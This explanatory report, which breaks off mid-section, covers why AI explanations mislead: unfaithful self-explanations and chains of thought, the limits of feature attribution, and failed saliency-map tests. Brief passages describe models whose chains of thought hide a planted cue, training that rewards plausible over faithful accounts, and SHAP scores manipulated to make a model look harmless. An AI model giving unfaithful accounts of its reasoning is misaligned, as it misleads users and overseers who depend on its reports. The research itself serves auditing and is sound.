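# Where misleading AI explanations come from: model training, explanation methods and human interpretation

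## What a misleading explanation is and where it can arise

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use machine-learning models to score loan applications, read scans, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend and sort job candidates. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from patterns in data. Even the developers of most modern models can't tell from inspecting the program why it gave a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI have built methods that produce explanations for these outputs. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also write explanations of their own answers when asked. Both kinds of explanation can be convincing but wrong about why the model gave its output.

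*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research in philosophy and psychology, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The question usually implies a contrast, such as why a bank refused a loan rather than approving it. People rarely want every cause and instead pick one or two, so incomplete explanations are normal and need not mislead. Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification, which shows why a decision is good but need not describe how anyone reached it. Much of the trouble with AI explanations comes from readers mistaking a justification for an explanation.

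### Faithful, plausible and misleading

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language-processing software, distinguishes two qualities that earlier work had often treated as one. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly reports what caused the model's output. It can have either quality without the other.

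Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a plausible explanation with no claim to faithfulness is a text generator. Developers take a model that makes decisions and add a second component that writes a sentence explaining each decision. They train this component on explanations written by people, so it learns what human explanations sound like, but nothing in the training ties its sentences to the computation that produced the decision. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend could take the attached sentence for the model's reasoning, whereas an unconvincing sentence would at least have put the judge on guard. Jacovi and Goldberg think plausibility without faithfulness may be the worst combination of all.

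Even a faithful explanation can mislead if the reader misinterprets it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) describe a person looking at a chart of how much each feature of a case raised or lowered a model's score. The person correctly identifies the most important features, sees that one of them lowered the score, and concludes that increasing it would improve the result. The chart doesn't show what would happen if that feature changed. Xuan and colleagues attribute such errors partly to the charts, which leave out details of how they were made that readers need to interpret them correctly, so people guess.

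A misleading explanation is one that leads its reader to a false belief about why the model gave its output. An unfaithful explanation that nobody believes is therefore not misleading. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) instead defines the term by trust, so that an explanation misleads if the user trusts a model that doesn't deserve it or distrusts one that does. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for cases where the model's prediction is wrong or the explanation method is unfaithful, and uses other terms for readers' mistakes. A definition based on beliefs about why the model gave its output is more useful for tracing an error to its source, because people trust and distrust software for many reasons unrelated to its explanations.

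Faithfulness is harder to check than to define. Nobody can observe a model's reasons directly, so researchers rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that different proxies can give different results. Asking people whether an explanation seems right can't test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility.

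Whether an explanation counts as faithful can depend on the proxy used to measure faithfulness. For Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, change one concept in the input at a time, such as a job candidate's gender, and measure how far the model's answers shift. They then check whether the concepts with large effects are also the ones that the explanations mention most. An explanation that names the wrong cause could pass a test of prediction if the wrong cause and the right one usually occur together, but it would do worse when researchers change the two separately.

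Researchers also disagree about what "faithful" should require. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires a faithful explanation to be sound reasoning as well as an accurate report. By that definition, a model with a foolish reason for its answer could never explain itself faithfully. This seems a bad result, because foolish reasons are the ones an auditor most wants to see. Accuracy alone is the better requirement, though it is still a matter of degree, since an explanation shorter than the computation has to leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

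### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods. The parts may be the entries on a loan form or the words in a text, where software often shows the scores as coloured highlighting. The scores look exact, but they have mathematical limits.

A self-explanation is a language model's own account of its answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give the example of a film review that calls a movie boring but visually all right. A model that judged the review negative might write that the word "boring" decided it, or that it would have judged the review positive if "boring" had been "great". Researchers disagree on how much a model can know about what determined its answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*,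 argue that a model writes its explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to the workings behind its answer. Mayne and colleagues hold that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm, where the model writes that the third side is 13 cm and adds the three sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm. Because this text comes first and can help the model reach the answer, it looks like a record of the work, but it may not be one. If the question also contained a planted line saying the perimeter was 32 cm, the model might copy 32 into its last step without mentioning where the number came from. A planted line that changes the answer in this way is called a cue.

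Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Users don't always see this text. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models show only a summary of it, while Anthropic's offer settings to show the raw text, a summary or neither. Summarizing the text can introduce further errors.

Finally, researchers who look inside a model label its parts. Barez and colleagues mention a part of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a label that is roughly "add something near 36 to something near 60". A label is a person's summary of when the part becomes active or what it seems to do, and it can overstate what the part does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, discuss systems that assemble named building blocks into a plan for each question. The plan describes exactly which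 blocks ran, but the names can still mislead readers because a block may not do what its name suggests. Readers are also quick to attribute human purposes to a model.

### How language models learn to explain

Training matters more for language models than for a loan-scoring formula because it shapes their explanations as well as their decisions. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text, including many passages where people give reasons for things. Developers then usually train the model on examples of instructions with good responses.

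Preference training comes next. People compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The usual formula, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes to Bradley and Terry, gives each response a score $r$ and sets the chance that people prefer the first response to the second at

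$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a response that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model then generates responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, stresses that the reward model is only a proxy for what developers want. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers have begun to use feedback from AI as well as from humans.

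Raters see the explanation but not the computation behind it, so they can reward plausibility far more easily than faithfulness. Agarwal and colleagues argue that current training therefore favours plausible explanations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) applies the same concern to chains of thought that users get from ordinary language models by prompting, because these are under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output.

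Outcome-based reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for a final result, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes the common form, in which a fixed rule, rather than a reward model, compares the output with a reference answer. The content of the chain of thought does not affect the reward, so the model is not rewarded for appealing to a rater or for explaining its reasoning faithfully.

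### One refusal, three possible sources

Training produces a model, an explanation step turns the model's computation into something a person can read, and a reader forms a belief from it. The explanation may come from an outside method such as SHAP or from the model's own writing. Bove and colleagues use a similar chain, in which a good explanation needs an accurate model, a faithful method and a user who understands the result. This report starts with training rather than accuracy because a model can be right for reasons that its explanation doesn't show. People are involved in both the first and last steps, as writers and raters of the training data and then as readers.

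In an invented example, a bank's model starts each applicant at 70 points and approves those who end with 60 or more. One applicant loses 8 points for her income and 12 for her postcode, so she finishes on 50 and is refused. She is told that her income was too low. If she believes this, she will look for a better-paid job. Her income did lower her score, but she would still have been refused without that deduction, with 58 points. She would have got the loan if the model had not deducted points for her postcode, because her score would have been 62.

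The explanation step alone could cause this. Suppose the bank's software explains the model by fitting a simple rule to its past decisions. Nearly everyone in her postcode earns under £25,000 and few applicants from elsewhere do, so the rule "refuse anyone under £25,000" reproduces almost all the decisions without using postcodes. The loan officer reads the rule correctly and passes it on. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model's every output and still hide a feature that users would object to, when the remaining features carry enough information to reconstruct the hidden one.

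The error could also come from training. Suppose a language model makes the same decision and also writes the letter. During preference training, raters preferred refusal letters about income to ones about addresses, because they thought a proper lender looks at income. So the model learned to write about income. The bank sends the letter unaltered, and the applicant understands it correctly. She can be misled this way without anyone intending to deceive her.

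Training a model on human-written reasons can also make its explanations misleading. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a model that calls a film review negative because the review contains the word "Iran". The model's highlighting component has learned to copy the words that people mark as their reasons, and people avoid giving a country as a reason, so it highlights "disappointed" instead.

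The reader's own assumptions could also make a correct explanation misleading. This time the officer has a correct chart, with 8 points off for income and 12 off for postcode. He assumes that no sensible lender cares about an address in itself, so he reads the postcode bar as another measure of income and tells the applicant that her income was too low. Such assumptions about how a sensible reasoner would reach the output are the reader's priors.

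These three histories look the same to the applicant. The bank could tell them apart by holding two stages fixed, varying the third, and checking whether the error changes. This follows what Miller calls interventionist theories of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first changes the second. The bank would first resubmit the form with a different postcode to confirm that the postcode mattered. Then it could run another explanation method on the same model and show the result to the same officer. If the postcode now turns up, the explanation step was at fault. To test training, it would need a second model that differs only in what the raters preferred, and would give it the same request for a letter. To test interpretation, it could keep the model and the chart the same and tell the officer what the postcode bar measures.

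Self-explanations make this harder to carry out. Retraining a language model may change its decisions as well as its letters, so the bank would have to check that the retrained model still penalises the postcode. If it doesn't, a letter about income might be true. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that asking for an explanation may influence the decision. Some failures don't arise at a single stage. Bove and colleagues point to errors that come from a mismatch between two components, neither of which is defective, and changing either one could remove the error.

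An error can also survive a change to training even when training was enough to produce it, because raters and readers are often similar people with the same ideas about lenders. If the model is retrained so that its letters mention the postcode, an officer who takes postcodes for a measure of income may still tell applicants that they earn too little. A stage can therefore be a source of the error even if changing it alone makes no difference.

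## Mathematical limits of feature attribution

The bank in the invented example could read its deductions directly from the model because the model only added a few numbers. Most models combine their inputs in more complicated ways, so software has to work out how much of the output to attribute to each input. It can do this in several reasonable ways, but researchers have proved that the most popular ones leave out information their users often want.

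### How SHAP and Integrated Gradients compute scores

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a prize among players who won it together. Here the players are the features. The prize is the gap between the model's output for one case and its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. The software starts with every feature at baseline values, switches the features one at a time to their values in the case at hand, and records how far the output moves at each switch. The movement can depend on which features came earlier, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. With $d$ features, feature $j$ gets the score

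$$\Phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the average output when the features in $S$ have their values from the case and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

For a model that only adds up separate contributions, the formula gives each feature its contribution in this case minus its average contribution over the baseline. The refused applicant lost 8 points for her income and 12 for her postcode. If the average applicant loses 3 and 2, SHAP gives her income −5 and her postcode −10. These add up to −15, the gap between her 50 points and the average of 65. If the bank instead uses only her neighbours as the baseline, her postcode gets a score of 0, because they also lose 12 points for it. Both sets of scores are correct, but the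 first explains why she did worse than the average applicant and the second why she did worse than her neighbours.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients for neural networks. Its baseline is usually a single neutral input, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way. For a model $F$, feature $i$ gets

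$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The fraction inside the integral is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes at one point on the line as feature $i$ changes.

Sundararajan and colleagues considered comparing attribution methods by experiment, for example by blanking out the pixels with the highest scores and checking whether the model became less confident. But the model might lose confidence just because it had not been trained on such damaged images. They found no experiment that could separate the effects of damaged data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method. So they listed properties that a good method should have and looked for a method that had them.

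Two of these properties matter for what follows. A method is complete if its scores for a case always add up to the model's output for that case minus the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild technical conditions.

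These properties don't settle what the scores should be. For example, a model might output the smaller of two numbers. If the baseline is 0 for both and the actual input is 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the input. SHAP gives each number half, because whichever number is switched to its actual value first, the output changes only when the second is switched. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other. Such disagreements are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the features in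 the same order. Sarpong and Commey trace many of the disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline.

### Why a score doesn't predict the effect of a change

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed, as the chart reader in Xuan and colleagues' example did on seeing that a feature had lowered the score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for rich enough classes of models, someone using any complete and linear method may predict the effect of such a change no better than by guessing.

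Even in a model with one feature, an attribution score of 0 doesn't show whether changing the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Let $f(x)=4x(1-x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. The output is 0 at both points, so any method that satisfies completeness gives the feature a score of 0. But lowering $x$ from 1 to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.36. The feature also gets a score of 0 in the model $-4x(1-x)$, where the same change lowers the output to −0.36, and in a model that always outputs 0, where the change has no effect.

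Positive scores can also mislead about how the output responds to a change in the feature. The models $x$ and $x+4x(1-x)$ both go from 0 at the baseline $x=0$ to 1 at the input $x=1$, so both give $x$ a score of 1. Lowering $x$ to 0.9 lowers the first model's output to 0.9 but raises the second's to 1.26.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know, say, whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly. Call "it rises" the null hypothesis and "it falls" the alternative. The user looks at the scores and decides by any rule at all, including a random one. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Each is measured on the model where the rule does worst. Then for any complete and linear method,

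$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

The proof uses two models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. Suppose the user's rule rejects the null hypothesis with probability $p$ given that score. Then specificity is at most $1-p$ and sensitivity is at most $p$. To build such a pair, Bilodeau and colleagues keep each model's behavior near the input and change its output farther away, where some of the baseline lies. This changes the average output over the baseline and therefore, by completeness, the score, which they can set to any value.

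This construction assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside that range is enough. The construction also assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models can't, because their slope is the same everywhere. A linear model's scores therefore do show what changing the feature would do.

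The score of 0 in the first example is correct for the contrast between an input of 1 and an input of 0, but the user was asking about the contrast between 1 and 0.9. The plain gradient at $x=1$ is −4, which gives the right answer for small changes but the wrong one for the contrast between 1 and 0. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although the feature is responsible for the whole rise from the baseline.

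The theorem covers every rule for interpreting the scores, so even a more careful reader could not get the missing information from them, and the limit therefore lies in the explanation step. But a reader who knew what the scores measure would draw no conclusion about small changes and would not be misled. The false belief comes from a mismatch between what the scores measure and what the reader thinks they measure. The bank could prevent it either by computing something else or by telling the reader what the scores mean.

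Experts make this mistake too. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of Liu and colleagues, who studied eligibility rules for cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. That conclusion may have been true, but near-zero values could not establish it.

### How far the result reaches

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about the worst case because it requires a rule to work for every model in the class. Training might rarely produce the models on which a rule fails, but the researchers give two reasons to think the problem is wider. One is a calculation with very simple curves, such as $ax^2-x$ with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve. For a range of baselines, the attribution score at $x=1$ and the curve's slope there have different signs between a quarter and a half of the time.

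The other reason is an experiment with eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each and examined whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range and running the network. Answers based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. The experiment is better evidence about ordinary models than the theorem is, but it covers only small networks and these two questions.

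Knowing that a model is simple can help. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the model's output for the case left open. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the largest number of questions it can ask about one case. The SHAP scores for an applicant depend only on the tree's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with her. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite set of cases that share no feature value with her in tiny regions and predict anything for them without affecting her scores.

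A decision tree of depth at most $K$ has at most $2^K$ compartments, so it can't do this indefinitely, and SHAP becomes informative, but only in the weak sense that it rules out at least one pattern. The result is still of practical use to developers, and Günther and colleagues suggest publishing facts about the model's simplicity or stability along with the explanation.

A user with access to the model can also skip the scores and query it directly, as the bank did when it resubmitted the form with a different postcode. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can show whether the output responds to a feature, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. The user tries random values of the feature within the range of interest. If the output differs at one value, the limit means that it also differs at nearby values, so each try has a fair chance of finding a difference.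 The chance of missing the response shrinks with every try, and there are no false alarms. The same limit would not help SHAP or Integrated Gradients, because the theorem still holds with it.

Direct querying takes many more runs when features have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models that respond to the change. For one feature, a dozen would be enough. The user also has to ask a precise question. The bank can answer "Would she have been approved with another postcode and the same income?" by running the model, but "How important was her postcode?" has no definite answer until somebody chooses what to compare it with.

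### Scores that depend on inputs that never occur

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the feature scores. If LIME alters each feature separately, it can produce a copy that describes a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The training data contained nobody like this, so training did not ensure that the model's output for such a person is sensible, but LIME still fits the formula to that output.

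SHAP has the same problem when it mixes an applicant's values with those of other people. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that Shapley methods query the model on combinations "very different from anything seen during training" and suspected that this could distort the scores.

As an extreme case, suppose a loan form records income twice, once from the applicant and once from the tax office, and the two figures always agree. Three models use these figures in thousands of pounds. The first outputs the applicant's figure, the second outputs the tax office's, and the third doubles the applicant's figure and subtracts the tax office's. All three give the same output for every real applicant. But for someone who earns £10,000 more than average, the usual version of SHAP gives the two figures scores of 10 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 10 in the second, and 20 and −10 in the third. A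 reader of the third set of scores would think that a high income on the tax record had counted against the applicant.

Günther and colleagues prove that when two inputs are always equal, as they are here, a developer can change a model's SHAP scores without changing its prediction for any real person. The developer changes the model's output only for input combinations that never occur. This can give the model the SHAP scores of a different model that makes the same prediction for the applicant. A dishonest developer could do this to make a model look harmless.

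Another version of SHAP avoids impossible people by averaging over real cases that share the features switched so far, instead of mixing values freely. In the example, it gives each income figure a score of 5 in all three models, because the scores depend only on the models' outputs for real people. The tax office's figure therefore gets half the credit even in the first model, which doesn't use it. An auditor who wants to know whether a program uses postcodes would find this version misleading, since a postcode could get a large score just because it predicts income well. The two versions agree in general only when the features are statistically independent, which is rare in lending data.

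### Why retraining can reorder correlated features

Correlated features also cause trouble when a bank retrains its model. Banks often rank features by their average importance over all applicants, and retraining can make correlated features swap places in that ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Here, a ranking is faithful to a model if it puts features in the order of their scores in that model, which is a narrower requirement than reporting what caused an output. It is stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained. It is complete if it ranks one feature above the other in every pair, a sense unrelated to scores adding up.

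A feature ranking cannot be complete, stable and faithful if training can produce models that score the features in different orders. Suppose that income scores higher than the debt-to-income ratio in one model and lower in another. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first. If it puts income first, stability requires the same order for the second model, but faithfulness requires the debt-to-income ratio to come first there because it has the higher score. Putting the debt-to-income ratio first leads to the same contradiction in the first model.

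Caraker and colleagues checked this proof in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. It needs no assumption beyond the existence of two models with opposite orders. (They also describe Bilodeau and colleagues as having proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

Correlation between two features makes it likely that models will rank them in opposite orders but does not guarantee it, because one feature may matter so much more that it always ranks higher. In data from the lender Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs, one with a correlation of 0.86, and none had an unstable ranking. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98 and almost equal importance, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons between retrained models.

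Caraker and colleagues also calculate how lopsided the scores can get in boosted trees, a popular kind of model for loan data. Training builds the trees one after another, and each tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. If two features carry much of the same information, whichever one the program happens to use first takes the shared part and leaves less for the other. For two equally useful features with correlation $\rho$, they derive a ratio between the scores of

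$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

At $\rho=0.8$ the feature used first would get about 2.8 times the score of the other.

This formula depends on further axioms, including that a feature's score is proportional to the number of times the trees use it. Lean can verify that the ratio follows from the axioms but not that real trees satisfy them, and real trees often don't. At $\rho=0.9$ the formula predicts a ratio of 5.3, while Caraker and colleagues measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. The formula is a rough guide at best, but the impossibility proof doesn't depend on it.

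The order can matter in credit decisions because US law requires lenders to give applicants the main reasons for a refusal. Caraker and colleagues describe a lender that cites insufficient income, but would have cited excessive debt relative to income if its model's training had started from a different random number. They say this could happen about half the time. In their own test on synthetic data, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two features, the order flipped only 8% of the time. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants would have got a different top reason from at least one of 25 retrained models.

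Each of those letters could still accurately describe the model behind it. Here the explanation changes because training produced a different model, and the applicant is misled only if she takes the reason as a lasting fact about the lender. She might spend a year paying off debt and then find that the retrained model gives more weight to income.

To see how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features was ranked in the opposite of its usual order in more than 10% of the models. The survey counted any correlated pair, including ones near the bottom of the ranking, although the paper's introduction describes the result as the "most important feature" changing. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest, which have more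 pairs that could flip. These are benchmark datasets, and a bank that had already removed redundant features might see less of the problem.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would not show how often people are misled. Theorems and flip rates establish what a reader can't safely conclude from a score or a ranking, but experiments with people are needed to measure how many loan officers draw the unsafe conclusion and how many of those are right by luck.

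Caraker and colleagues propose training many models, averaging the scores, and reporting a tie when the remaining difference is too small to trust. In their synthetic tests, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate for correlated pairs from 16–19% to under 4%. Some pairs need more models; the two tumour measurements still flipped 30% of the time with 25. The lender pays for the extra training and gives up a strict ranking, so the letter would name income and the debt ratio jointly as the main reasons.

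The average is the better answer for a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict cancer, because it doesn't depend on the chance effects of one training run. It is less useful to the refused applicant, because only one of the 25 models turned her down, and that model may have given her debt ratio far more weight than her income.

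## Tests of explanation methods on models whose workings are known

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that distinguished a faulty explanation method from a faulty model. Researchers have since addressed this problem by preparing models whose workings they partly know. They can erase what a model has learned by replacing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones. A method that explains what the model learned should then give a very different result. Researchers can also train a model to follow a rule they choose, confirm that it does, and check whether the explanation reveals the rule.

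Both designs isolate the explanation step. Researchers already know what the model does, so they can't attribute a mismatch between the explanation and the model's behavior to training. They can also compare explanations by computer, without relying on a reader. The designs suit methods applied from outside the model better than self-explanations, because a language model with random weights can't write anything sensible.

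### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map is a feature attribution that scores each pixel of an image and displays the scores as a second image, in which high-scoring pixels stand out. The simplest kind shows the gradient at each pixel. These maps look noisy, so researchers developed methods that produce cleaner ones. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with noise added. Guided Backpropagation traces the output back through the network and discards negative values on the way. GradCAM finds the broad regions that matter to one of the network's last layers, and Guided GradCAM multiplies its map by the one from Guided Backpropagation. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that the developers of such methods judged the maps by eye.

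In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps on Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They replaced Inception's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output and ending with the whole network, and made new maps at each stage. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same even when the network retained nothing it had learned.

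Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In its map of a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by score, ignoring plus and minus signs, the ranking also stayed similar. When they included the signs, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A person looking at the map could easily miss this change.

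In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. They trained new networks until more than 95% of their answers on these images matched the shuffled labels. The networks could do this only by memorising, and they did no better than guessing on new images. Gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps again differed from those of properly trained networks. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0, and the digit was still plainly visible in the Integrated Gradients maps.

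Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which draws a line wherever an image's brightness changes sharply. An edge detector uses no neural network or training data, yet its pictures looked strikingly like the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. People expect a bird-recognising network to use the bird's outline, so they may take a map that shows the outline as confirmation that the network works properly.

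Integrated Gradients partly redraws the image because it multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by an average gradient. For example, five pixels across the stroke of a digit might have brightness 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and a random network's average gradients for them might be 0.7, −1.2, 0.5, −0.9 and 0.3. With a black baseline, the scores are 0, 0, 0.5, −0.9 and 0. Another random network would give the two bright pixels different scores, but the dark pixels would always get 0. If the scores are plotted without their signs, the stroke appears whichever random network is used.

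Even plain gradients can trace edges in some networks. Adebayo and colleagues worked out why for a tiny network that slides a 3×3 grid of weights $w$ over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Its gradient at the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{k,m},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured region every $a$ is the same, so all the pixels get the same gradient. Near an edge some are 1 and some are 0, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up, even if the weights are random.

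According to Chaszczewicz, Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that failing the random-weights test doesn't show that a method ignores the weights in general. A network's architecture imposes some structure on images before training, and for some combinations of method and task this is enough to produce a sensible-looking map. That is a fair point about the methods, but a map that looks the same with and without training still can't be used to find out what the network learned.

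Passing the tests doesn't prove that a method is accurate either. Plain gradients passed both, but a gradient can be 0 for a feature that is responsible for the whole output. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example, the output rises with the feature and then goes flat, and the gradient is 0 on the flat part.

### Shortcuts planted in X-rays

A method that responds to training may still miss a particular fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted faults in networks that sort hand X-rays by bone age. They pasted a hospital's tag onto the training X-rays of children before puberty, so that a network could identify this group without using the bones. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead of the tag.

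To confirm that a network relied on the tag, the researchers added the tag to X-rays that the network had placed in other groups. They counted the network as relying on it if more than 85% of these X-rays moved to the pre-puberty group. In the ordinary networks used for comparison, none of the planted features moved more than 10% of images. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

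Then they made saliency maps for tagged images and compared each with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On their scale, identical maps score 1 and two random pictures score well below 0.1.

| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
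| Dogs, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it, so an engineer could not conclude from a highlighted tag that the network was using it. Guided Backpropagation scored highest in every row, including the two where a faithful map would not highlight the tag. This fits its failure in the 2018 tests, because a method that redraws the image will also redraw the tag. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

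An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that tag-reliant and ordinary networks gave for such X-rays and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. The similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. The maps from those three did differ, but an engineer with a single network has no second map to compare, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to this study, proposes a different way to compare methods and argues that some may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

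Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend dog-breed networks for use. People who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the faulty network a median of 3 with an explanation and 4 without. Among those who had been warned, only users of a method called TCAV gave it a median as low as 2. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user supplies, so it can find the tag only if someone thinks to test for it.

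Chaszczewicz warns that success in tests with known answers may not carry over to real cases, and this applies to tests with planted features. A real shortcut in hospital data could be as hard to see as the blur, and nobody would have a list of features to check.

### Labels for the parts of a language model

Language models turn each token into a long list of numbers, called its activations, and every layer computes a new list. Each position in the list is a neuron. To label a neuron, researchers usually run many texts through the model, collect the ones that make the neuron most active, and look for what those texts have in common.

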